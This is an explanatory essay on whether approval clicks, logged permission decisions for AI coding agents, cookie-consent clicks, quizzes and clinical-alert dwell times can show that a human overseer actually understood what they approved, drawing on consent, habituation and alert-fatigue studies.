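# Can proof-of-attention requirements show that a human overseer understood anything?

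## What the signals record and what understanding would be

Proof of attention is a recorded act that a system requires as evidence that a person engaged with something. It may be a click on "I agree", a minimum number of seconds on a page, a typed reason or a pass mark in a short quiz. Websites use these requirements to record consent, hospitals use them when software warns a doctor about a prescription, and employers use them in compulsory training. Developers have also built many artificial intelligence (AI) systems to stop before a risky step until a person approves it, and the organisation running the system can keep the approval as evidence that a human was in charge.

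The person who approves is an overseer, someone whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and who can stop or change them. The volume of work to approve has grown so quickly that whether the recorded act shows this person understood anything is now a practical question. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic put 26% of its research and development in August 2026 in a category where its model Claude "leads", meaning the AI completes most of the task while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the output.

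### One approval and its log entry

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer asks it to free some disk space, and it proposes a command that deletes a directory. The program pauses and lets the developer choose "yes", "yes, and don't ask again", or "no". The developer picks "yes".

Anthropic publishes a list of what an organisation can log about that moment. Each entry records the time, a sequence number, the name of the tool, an identifier for the call, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. The source field distinguishes a one-time yes, a yes that saves a standing rule, a no, a prompt the user dismissed without answering, and a decision the software made automatically. The entry omits the text of the command unless someone turns on a setting for tool details. A tracing feature, off by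 default, adds the time the program spent waiting for an answer. The log of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, has much the same decision fields, and Cowork events always include the user's email address, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page.

The entry records at most that someone using this account said yes to this command at a certain second, after a four-second wait.

### From the entry to the claim

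That entry supports the claim that a person reviewed the deletion only if six things are true: someone was present, the program showed them the item, they paid attention to it, they understood it, they judged it, and they were free to say no.

The logs are not fully reliable evidence even that a person was present. When a developer runs Claude Code from another program instead of typing into it, the log lists "user" as the source of both the original approval and later calls that match it, so an entry can attribute a decision to a person who never saw the command. Versions before 2.1.216 also logged permission requests that failed for technical reasons as rejections by the user. An email address identifies an account, and the person at the keyboard is usually, but not always, the account's owner.

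*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), lists "information availability" as a precondition of monitoring, meaning that the cues that would reveal a problem must be accessible, observable and timely. For example, a prompt may display a delete command in full but omit that the directory holds the only copy of last month's results, which an overseer could not learn from the prompt however closely they read it.

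Attention and grasp correspond to what Gaube and colleagues call detecting the relevant cues and interpreting them. The waiting time in the log limits how much attention a person could have paid, but it doesn't show that they paid any. Nobody reads forty lines of code in two seconds, but a person who took two minutes may have spent them doing something else. The log records nothing about grasp. Adding an explanation to the screen doesn't show that the person understood either, since explanations, in Gaube and colleagues' reading of the research, do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

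A person can grasp what a command does without evaluating it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, and it can affect people who are able to evaluate the suggestion. The developer who knows what the delete command does may approve it because the agent has been right all morning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's clause on this problem, under which overseers must be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

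Whether a reviewer is free to say no depends mostly on the organisation. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether intervention is feasible given its cost and the time available. They warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance, and about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that overriding the system must carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". A reviewer who sees that a deletion is a mistake, but knows that her manager counts rejections against her, may approve it and leave the same log entry as a reviewer who missed the mistake.

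Somebody who can explain what was wrong with a proposed command was almost certainly present and attending, so good evidence of grasp is also good evidence of the earlier steps, whereas evidence of presence does little to establish the later ones. If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all six would hold together only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The 90% is illustrative, but it shows how a conclusion that depends on several likely steps can be only slightly more likely than not.

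### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their example, an AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans, and a radiologist who notices a false alarm overrides it and corrects the report. If she instead signs whatever the tool produces, she signs just as many reports, but patients are no safer than they would be without her.

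*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a person oversees a process only if they are systematically prepared for, and in a position to carry out, conscious monitoring and intervention that substantially reduces risk. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, is part of the process but does not oversee it. This narrower usage has some merit, but people ordinarily call whoever holds the job an overseer, and it seems clearer to keep that usage and ask separately whether the person does the job well.

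Both definitions require the human to understand something. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervention depends on having the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. They leave open how to establish that a person has this understanding, and a definition of understanding would help with that.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers have tried to say what understanding adds to knowledge. *Understanding* (Grimm, 2009) gives the example of a cup of coffee that spills when a woman's knee knocks the table. Someone who hears this from a reliable witness knows why the coffee spilled, but might be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled without a knock. A person who understands why the coffee spilled can answer questions like these. On Grimm's account, they grasp how the parts of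 the situation depend on one another.

An approval screen often puts the overseer in the position of the person who heard about the coffee. The agent supplies a short description, such as "removes old build files", which may well be true. A developer who believes this description will know what the command is for, but may not know whether the files can be regenerated or what the command would do if the folder name were blank.

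Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) calls the extra element in understanding "cognitive control". In her example, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), I can accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. To understand, I must be able to draw a variety of inferences from the connection. The same entry describes car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will, or will not, alter the others.

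Not everyone agrees that this makes understanding a special state of mind. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that the abilities are of the same kind as those in ordinary knowledge, and that they are not practical know-how like riding a bicycle. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial". The dispute matters little for testing overseers. Sullivan herself reports considerable agreement that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why something is so, and a person can be asked to do these things.

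The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that feeling that you understand something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when their explanation is badly wrong. A ticked box beside "I have read and understood" therefore shows, at best, that the person sincerely felt they understood.

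An overseer understands a decision if she can say what it does and why, predict its effects, and notice when it is wrong. How much she needs to understand depends on the task. The radiologist has to know what bleeding looks like on a scan and where the tool tends to fail, but she doesn't need to know the mathematics of the neural network. Bodkin and colleagues apply the same principle in their proposed audits, in which researchers explain their own AI-assisted work to an independent examiner without AI help. They ask for deep understanding of a contribution's design, its behaviour as implemented and the process that produced it, and for good familiarity with the key findings. They ask for no more understanding of the AI model's inner workings than the field as a whole has. They also allow a team to divide the understanding among its members, provided that some responsible human understands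 each key aspect.

Whether a reviewer understood an action well enough to approve it depends on what is at stake. A developer who understands a delete command well enough to approve it on a scratch machine may not understand it nearly well enough to approve it on the server that holds customer records.

### Whether a signal tracks understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, but psychologists have long measured qualities like this. They call a measure valid if it tracks what people say it tracks. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where no available yardstick fully defines the quality being measured. It describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. A claim that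 the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the scores might instead reflect academic ambition. If the scores also rise with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and are unrelated to the student's career aims, the ambition explanation looks weak.

A record of attention can likewise have several explanations. An overseer might pass a quiz about an AI system because they understand the system, or because they are good at multiple-choice questions, remember the slide shown just before the quiz, or had help from a colleague.

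A measure of understanding can be checked even when no better measure exists. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, a very poor instrument, and noticed that a column of mercury roughly agreed with it. The mercury proved more regular than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, and it eventually replaced touch as the standard. Rough, independent indicators of understanding can support one another in a similar way, but few organisations do the work this requires before they introduce a checkbox.

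Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), wrote that validity is a property of the meaning people give to a score, not of the test itself. He used "score" for any coding of consistent behaviour, which would include a log of clicks. The same click can be decent evidence that an account holder authorised a payment but worthless as evidence that they understood the terms.

Messick described two ways an interpretation of a test score can go wrong. The test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of what it is supposed to cover, as when a quiz tests the name of a procedure but never its consequences. Or the score may depend on things unrelated to the quality being measured. Sometimes these make the test harder. A reviewer who understands a system well may fail a written question because its English is difficult, and a demand for a verbal explanation carries some of this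 risk too, if Grimm is right that people can understand things they cannot put into words. Sometimes they make the test easier, because the wording gives the answer away or the material is already familiar. This irrelevant easiness is one source of false passes, in which a person produces the required signal without understanding.

### How much a signal should change anyone's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a signal provides about understanding. It is the probability that someone who understood would produce the signal, divided by the probability that someone who did not understand would produce it. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information about understanding. Multiplying the odds that a person understands before the signal arrives by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

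Suppose 50 of 100 reviewers understand the system in front of them. If all of them must click before they can continue, all 100 click. The probability of a click is 1 in both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reviewer who clicked still has a 50% chance of understanding. Requiring the click is enough to produce this result, even if no reviewer is lazy.

Suppose a quiz replaces the click, and 90% of the people who understand pass it, along with 30% of those who don't. Then 45 of the 50 people who understand pass, as do 15 of the 50 who don't, and those 15 are false passes. Of the 60 people who passed, 75% understand. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, which turns even odds into odds of three to one.

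The value of a pass also depends on how many people understood to begin with:

| Share who understand beforehand | After a compulsory click | After passing the quiz | After failing the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 56% |

Where understanding is rare, three quarters of those who pass this quiz still lack it. An organisation can't tell from the pass rate how many of its reviewers understand if it has no idea of the starting share. The 90% and the 30% are also invented. To estimate them for a real quiz, the organisation would need another way to find out who understands, which is Cronbach and Meehl's problem again.

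We also cannot simply multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals. Two quizzes with a ratio of 3 each would raise even odds of understanding to nine to one only if people who do not understand were no more likely to pass one quiz when they had passed the other. If the same colleague supplies the answers to both, the second quiz adds almost no evidence.

Ratios also change with use. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Suppose reviewers cannot start work until they pass, and the answers begin to circulate. If the pass rate among those who do not understand climbs from 30% to 80%, the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.1, and a pass raises a 50% chance that a reviewer understands to only 53%. The overall pass rate goes up from 60% to 85%, which would look like improvement on a manager's dashboard.

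### Measuring understanding and causing it

People defend proof-of-attention requirements with two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the requirements measure understanding, and the second is that they cause some understanding, because people who expect a quiz will read more carefully.

A quiz can increase understanding without showing who understands. If 50 of 100 reviewers understand the material, and the prospect of a quiz leads 20 of the others to study and learn it, 70 will understand. But if the quiz is so easy that all 100 pass, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't show which reviewers understand. An unannounced, well-designed test could accurately identify who understands while teaching them nothing.

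The two claims need different evidence, and a high completion rate is not evidence for either. To test whether the signal measures understanding, researchers would take people who all face the requirement, find out independently who understands, and compare how often those who understand and those who don't produce the signal. To test whether the requirement causes understanding, they would compare people who face it with people who don't, preferably assigned at random, and judge both groups by something other than the signal.

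*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user study of approval screens for AI agents, shows why it helps to keep the quantities separate. With a conventional screen, participants scored 57.1% on comprehension questions, approved 66 of 120 unsafe proposals, and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. With a screen that assembled the evidence into an account of the action's consequences, they scored 81.7%, approved 29 of 120, and took 33.2 seconds. Better information on the screen seems to have improved understanding. Time also increased, but that does not make it a measure of understanding, because comparing two screens does not show whether slower participants understood more than faster ones using the same screen.

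Bodkin and colleagues intend their audits mainly to measure understanding. If the contributors cannot explain their work, its development stops until they can. As a secondary benefit, Bodkin and colleagues expect that people who know an audit may come will take more trouble to understand their work. They base this on a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. For AI laboratories, the benefit is still a prediction. If it holds, it would extend to work that no auditor examines, although nobody would have measured how well people understood that work.

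Often there is no evidence that even human involvement itself leads to improvement. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the scholar Ben Green's judgement that putting a human in the loop may appear to satisfy legal and philosophical principles, but that no empirical evidence shows it helps. A proof-of-attention requirement can also do harm by taking time away from reading. A reviewer with an hour for sixty approvals has one minute for each, and if she must spend twenty seconds typing a reason, she loses a third of the time she could have spent reading what she is approving.

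## Clicking to accept: consent banners and terms of service

Most people give proof of attention several times a day, by clicking "Accept all" on a cookie banner or agreeing to terms of service they have not opened. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some store the contents of a shopping basket, while others let advertisers follow the visitor from site to site. European law requires sites to ask before they store any cookies that the service does not strictly need. Researchers can study these clicks on a scale that few workplaces allow, by changing a banner's design and recording how thousands of visitors respond.

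A consent banner nearly always interrupts something the visitor is trying to do, such as read an article, much as a permission prompt in a coding tool holds up a developer who wants to run a program. Clicking once is usually the quickest way to get back to the article.

### Joining NameDrop

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The law professor Sovern says the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. On the sign-up page, 74% chose a "quick join" option that let them accept the privacy policy without opening it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read at normal adult speed.

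Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had planted clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required the user's first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

On these figures, clicking to agree was at best very weak evidence that a person had noticed the clauses. About 11 of the 543 noticed them and about 505 agreed. Even if all 11 agreed, so did 494 of the 532 who noticed nothing, a false pass rate of 93%. The likelihood ratio of agreeing, as a sign of having noticed, is then at most about 1.08. If the people who spotted the clause about their children tended to decline, the ratio falls below 1, and agreeing becomes slight evidence that a person had not read the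 terms.

Refusing the terms may have been more informative than accepting them. People who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than people who accepted. Perhaps they read far enough to find something they disliked, though people who were suspicious from the start might both read longer and decline more often.

In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) quotes one participant who wrote that "its a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages" when the site offers something more interesting. Participants who felt overloaded with information read less of the terms. This behavior does not seem limited to students, since a later study of older adults gave similar results. YFile, York University's news site, reports that 77.6% of the older adults accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and that those who opened the documents spent about 70 seconds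 on the policy and 81 seconds on the terms.

It is hard to call people careless for accepting consent pop-ups without reading them. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues collected the pop-ups of 680 popular British websites for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). A typical pop-up that listed the outside companies receiving data named 315 of them. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words, or 32 minutes of reading. In the American sample used in Farronato, Fradkin and Lin's *Designing Consent* (2025), people interacted with 53 different web domains a week. If every domain had a pop-up of that length, reading them all would take about 28 hours, so even a person who understood this would still click without reading.

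### Same words, different layout

How often people click "accept" depends a great deal on things other than what the banner tells them. If clicking reflected what they understood about a site's use of their data, the acceptance rate should depend mainly on that information.

In the largest test, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (*(Un)informed Consent*, 2019) recorded how 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website responded to different banners over about four months. In one experiment, some visitors saw a list of cookie categories, such as "analytics" and "marketing", with all the boxes already ticked. Others saw the same list and text with the optional boxes empty. Of the 1,380 people who submitted an answer to the ticked version, 83.55% accepted every category, compared with two (0.16%) of the 1,239 who answered the empty version.

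The software assigned the banners in rotation, so the two groups should have understood cookies about equally well, and nearly all the acceptances in the first group must have come from the pre-ticked boxes. The empty boxes were also an imperfect measure of what people wanted, because ticking them takes effort, and Utz and colleagues suggest that people who don't mind cookies may not bother. When visitors saw "Accept" and "Decline" buttons of equal prominence, more accepted than declined.

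Because one shopping site might not be typical, the researchers compared their results with three million records from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites. In those records, 98.84% of people accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 5.59% when they were not. In a separate experiment, 37.1% of visitors interacted in some way with a notice at the bottom left of the screen, compared with 2.9% for a thin bar at the top. Including a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference to whether people interacted with the notice.

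Nouwens and colleagues tested a less blatant change. Forty people in the United States each installed a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on every fourth page they visited, until they had answered 32. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page, so that refusing took extra clicks, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, but each person saw every design, so differences between people cannot explain the result.

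Farronato and colleagues ran a similar extension for a week with a broader group of American internet users, on thousands of websites. Hiding the reject option cut rejections by 17.8% when participants visited sites the researchers had chosen and by 9.4% in their ordinary browsing. These effects look smaller than those in the earlier study. Greying out the alternatives to "accept all" had a far smaller effect, raising acceptance by less than 2%. When every site showed the same neutral design, 30.8% of participants varied their answers from site to site, compared with 68.9% when the designs varied. A good part of the variation in those answers came from where the buttons were, though someone reading a log of them might think participants had judged each site separately.

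These experiments limit how high the likelihood ratio for "accept" could be, but they do not give its value, because none of them measured understanding directly. Suppose a tenth of the people who answered the pre-ticked banner understood it, and everyone who understood it accepted. For the overall acceptance rate to be 83.55%, about 82% of the people who did not understand it must also have accepted, which makes the ratio only about 1.2.

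Answers that go against the default could be decent evidence of attention. Someone who opens the list, allows two companies and refuses the other three has very probably looked at the list. But Nouwens and colleagues found only 17 answers of this kind among 1,280. A log of the other 99% wouldn't show who had paid attention, since a person who reads everything and wants no tracking also clicks "reject all".

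In a study by Nouwens and colleagues, blocking the page until visitors answered got more of them to respond, but there was no sign that it got them to think harder. The study compared a banner along the edge of the page with a barrier in the middle that stopped people from using the site. People ignored the banner 3.6 times as often as the barrier, and those who answered accepted at the same rate in both cases. Many approval prompts for AI agents are barriers of this kind.

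### What people think they chose

A person might click quickly because they already know what the buttons do. The evidence on this is discouraging.

When participants in Farronato and colleagues' experiment browsed normally, they most often accepted all cookies. Their second most common response was to close the banner without choosing. When asked what closing the banner does, 52.2% of participants said they believed it rejects cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Many records of consent in the United States may therefore come from people who believed they were refusing.

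Utz and colleagues asked visitors to the German site what would happen if they clicked "Decline". Of the 94 who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the website and another 12 thought the site would behave as if they had accepted. Visitors who had clicked on a notice could give several reasons: 44 of 61 said it annoyed them, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, and 13 said they clicked out of habit. Very few visitors took the survey, and those who did may have had stronger feelings about banners than most. Still, a person who clicks "Accept" because she thinks she will otherwise lose access to the site has misunderstood the choice, and her click looks the same as one from someone who understood it.

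Some sites record consent when the visitor has made no choice. Nouwens and colleagues found that 32.5% of the sites they examined counted something other than an explicit answer as consent, such as scrolling, closing the pop-up or merely visiting the page. They also cite work by Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos, who found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything. An auditor who saw only the stored signal could not tell whether the visitor had made a choice.

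### Repetition

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly. It happens even to conscientious, well-informed people, without their deciding to stop paying attention. Doctors who see the same alert many times a day are prone to it too.

Consent boxes seem to have trained people in this way before cookie banners were common. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve versions of one consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who might be expected to take such questions seriously. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made acceptance less likely. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one on sight. If so, the habit can carry over to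 boxes people have never seen before, and they may bring it to a new approval screen built from standard buttons.

For a more direct view, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later showings. It fell much less for a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time, and a second experiment that tracked mouse movements had similar results. This brain activity indicates how much visual processing a warning receives. It cannot show whether the person understood the danger, but someone who barely processes the text is unlikely to have understood it.

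A later, longer study by some of the same researchers, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Anthony Vance and colleagues, 2018), found that attention to warnings recovered partly overnight but still declined over a working week. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less. The decline was slower when the warnings changed their appearance, and people were still heeding those warnings at a high rate when the experiment ended. This is encouraging, but an overseer may hold the job for years, and it is unclear how long changing the warnings' appearance would keep working.

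Another approach makes the person do something with the important part of the message. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had participants dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, then changed one line to include information they needed. Some versions required people to act on that line before continuing, for instance by typing it out or moving the mouse across it. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw the plain dialog.

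A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), varied how many times people saw the dialog before the change. With the plain version, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. More repetition caused no such drop with the two versions that forced people to interact with the line. Each trial took place within a single session, so the results show that those two versions still worked after many repetitions in quick succession, but they provide little evidence about months of use.

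This is the best result in the literature for a forced act, but it depended on the designers knowing in advance which line would contain the danger. This matters for oversight because the important detail in an AI agent's action might be the folder name in one case and the time of day in the next. If the designers knew which detail mattered, they could often have the software check it. Typing the folder name shows that the reviewer processed it, but it is much weaker evidence that they noticed a problem elsewhere in the command.

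One finding appears to contradict this. Farronato and colleagues showed half their participants a banner at most every ten minutes and the other half at most every hour, and found no significant effect on what people chose. But the participants had presumably been clicking on banners for years, so a week of extra ones may have had little further effect on their attention. Habituation also need not change people's choices, since someone can accept after some thought on Monday and accept again without any on Friday.

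### What a click is good for

In contract law, a click effectively records assent, whether or not the person read the terms. English courts settled this principle for signatures long before the web. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to the terms. American courts treat clicks in much the same way, provided the site gave reasonable notice that there were terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to bind people who had clicked a download button when the terms were out of sight further down the page.

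This is sensible, because a seller cannot tell what a customer has read or understood, and if customers could escape a contract by saying they had not read it, no seller could rely on one. The rule puts the risk of not reading on the person who had the opportunity to read. It does not assume that people do read, so the NameDrop results do not undermine it. Lawyers would see no contradiction in Fortune's (2016) description, in its report on those results, of people signing legally binding contracts "without knowing what they say".

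People can accept the rule and still object to how companies use it. A company that profits when people click without reading has little reason to slow them down. Obar argues in ProMarket that companies share the blame for unread terms because they design sign-up pages that help people get past the consent materials quickly.

Data protection law requires more than contract law does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the company must be able to demonstrate that it was. Whether consent was informed depends on what the person had the means to know, which a click alone does not establish. Nouwens and colleagues checked only three basic conditions: that consent was explicit, that refusing was as easy as accepting, and that no optional boxes were pre-ticked. Just 11.8% of the sites met all three in 2019.

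The same click can bind a customer to a contract but not count as consent to tracking. Similarly, an approval in an AI agent's log may be enough to hold someone responsible for a deletion without showing that anyone checked it.

### Asking less often

European lawmakers have been trying to reduce the number of banners. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission complains of "consent fatigue" and calls a solution "long-overdue", as the lawyers Schöttle and Calabro note. The proposal would have required websites to respect a choice that people set once, for instance in their browser.

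Farronato and colleagues' estimates support that idea. People in their experiment spent about seven seconds on each banner. If every site had a banner, the researchers estimate that this time would be worth roughly $4 a week per person. They calculate that a single browser-level choice would leave people $3.70 a week better off than even the best-designed banner, mostly because it saves time. These figures depend on a model of what people want. They do not show that anyone would understand the browser setting better than they understand a banner, though it seems easier to get a person's attention for one decision than for 53 a week.

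The member states rejected the browser setting on 21 October 2026, when they agreed a negotiating position that deletes both articles containing the Commission's new cookie rules, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Sites would still have to ask for consent to most cookies, but not for six listed purposes, which include counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements that match only the page a person is reading. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

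Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that countries including Germany and France had opposed the Commission's plan because they feared for European businesses. Germany still voted against the final text, along with Austria and Estonia. It wanted a three-month wait, with exceptions that would let sites ask sooner. None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

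## Time on screen: clinical alerts

Since nearly everyone clicks, an organisation might learn more from how long people take before clicking. Hospitals can measure this. When a doctor orders a drug or opens a patient's file, the electronic health record may interrupt with an alert, for instance that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The doctor has to respond before continuing, and can usually override the alert by going ahead despite it.

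*An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which doctors overrode up to 95% of alerts. That figure is hard to interpret because a doctor who overrides an alert may have read it and discussed it with the patient, or may not have read it at all. When Baysari's team shadowed doctors on ward rounds, about half of the medication orders triggered at least one alert, and the doctors rarely read them. Dwell time, the time between an item appearing on screen and the person dismissing it, seemed to offer a way to tell whether a doctor had read an alert.

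### What the timer records

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, showed that a hospital could calculate dwell time from logs it already kept. The median dwell time for their 25,965 drug-interaction alerts was 8 seconds. The longest alert stayed open for 4,913 seconds (nearly 82 minutes), and the doctor presumably spent most of that time doing something else.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study. For 17 months, software at the Duke University Health System in North Carolina recorded, to a tenth of a second, when each pop-up alert appeared and when some action closed it. The 75 most common alerts appeared 1.2 million times to 3,796 doctors and other clinicians. The researchers excluded alerts that stayed open for more than ten minutes, because the person might have turned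 to another task. This rule would still include an alert left open during a two-minute phone call.

Clinicians closed 67% of the alerts about hospital inpatients in under 3 seconds, and 39% of those about outpatients. How long they took depended a good deal on what the alert made them do:

| Action needed to close the alert | Median, inpatients | Median, outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | 2.2 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
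| Cancel or exit | 2.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Change an order | 3.1 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Type a response or pick one from a menu | 7.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Typing takes time, and so does finding the right line in a menu. A hospital that added a compulsory menu to a one-click alert might see its dwell time triple even if nobody read the alert more carefully. (What people put in those boxes is a separate question.)

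Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for other alerts. Elias and colleagues point out that the safety alerts were rarer, may have been harder to interpret, and more often required a typed answer or a changed order. Each of these differences would keep an alert open longer even if clinicians took every alert equally seriously, so the extra time may not reflect greater concern.

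Difficulty has a similar effect on people reading advice from an AI system. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports experiments in which participants answered questions with help from a language model. The time they spent on its advice roughly matched the effort needed to find the answer in it, and they took much longer when the answer was implicit. Yet the aid that did most to help people rely on the model appropriately was easy to take in. Earlier experiments with medical alerts, cited by Baysari and colleagues, found that people responded faster to better-designed alerts. So dwell time can fall because people have stopped reading, or because someone has rewritten the alert so that it takes less reading.

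### Getting faster

Dwell times also fall as an alert becomes familiar. During the Duke study, some outpatient clinics introduced an alert for uncontrolled blood pressure, which prompted the clinician to acknowledge the reading and choose or type a response. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then dropped to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) followed a new alert from its first day at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert appeared when a patient's urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, which can lead to infection. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or just dismiss the alert. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. The average response time fell from 5.90 seconds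 the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.43 seconds the 60th time.

The guideline quoted in the alert is 18 words long, which takes four and a half seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about four words a second. The average doctor therefore had time to read it the first time but not the 60th. By then she had little need to reread the guideline, which was the same each time, but the patient was different. The alerts averaged about 57 per doctor, so many doctors never reached a 60th, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that made them faster.

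To test whether dismissal had become a habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a running score for habit strength:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α(a(t) − H(t))

Here H(t) is the score before alert number t. The action a(t) is 1 if the doctor dismisses that alert and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α sets how far one action moves the score. Every doctor's score starts at 0 because nobody had seen the alert before.

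With α = 0.05, the first dismissal moves the score from 0 to 0.05. The second closes a twentieth of the remaining gap to 1, bringing the score to 0.0975. After n dismissals in a row the score is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so 14 dismissals give about 0.51. If the doctor then acts on an alert, the score falls to about 0.49, and one more dismissal restores it. In this model, a habit of dismissing alerts builds slowly, and acting on a single alert barely weakens it.

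When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. Doctors with higher scores also dismissed alerts faster, and the pattern held from first-year interns to senior specialists. The researchers chose α rather than measuring it, and the score depends heavily on that choice. After 14 dismissals, the score is 0.13 with α = 0.01 and 0.77 with α = 0.1. The score was still associated with later dismissals at all three values of α.

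The formula uses only the doctor's past actions, however, so a reflex and a settled opinion can produce the same score. The alert appeared every time a doctor opened the patient's record until she answered it, and doctors received an average of about eight alerts for the same patient. A doctor who decided on Monday that a catheter should stay, but never entered the reason, would keep dismissing the alert all week and build up a high score. Wang and colleagues claim only an association between habit and dismissal, not a cause.

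### Whether slower people answer better

None of this shows that the slower doctors made better decisions. Elias and colleagues could not determine how closely time spent on an alert was related to its effectiveness or to a change in care. This gap is common in the field. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that the most common measures were the number of alerts and the rates at which people overrode or accepted them. Only three of the reviews reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

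Baysari and colleagues ran an experiment in which every alert had a correct response. They recruited 127 university students, gave them 15 minutes of training, and had them order drugs for fictional patients in the training version of a real hospital system. Students were supposed to cancel an order if an alert revealed a mistake in it, and override the alert if it did not apply.

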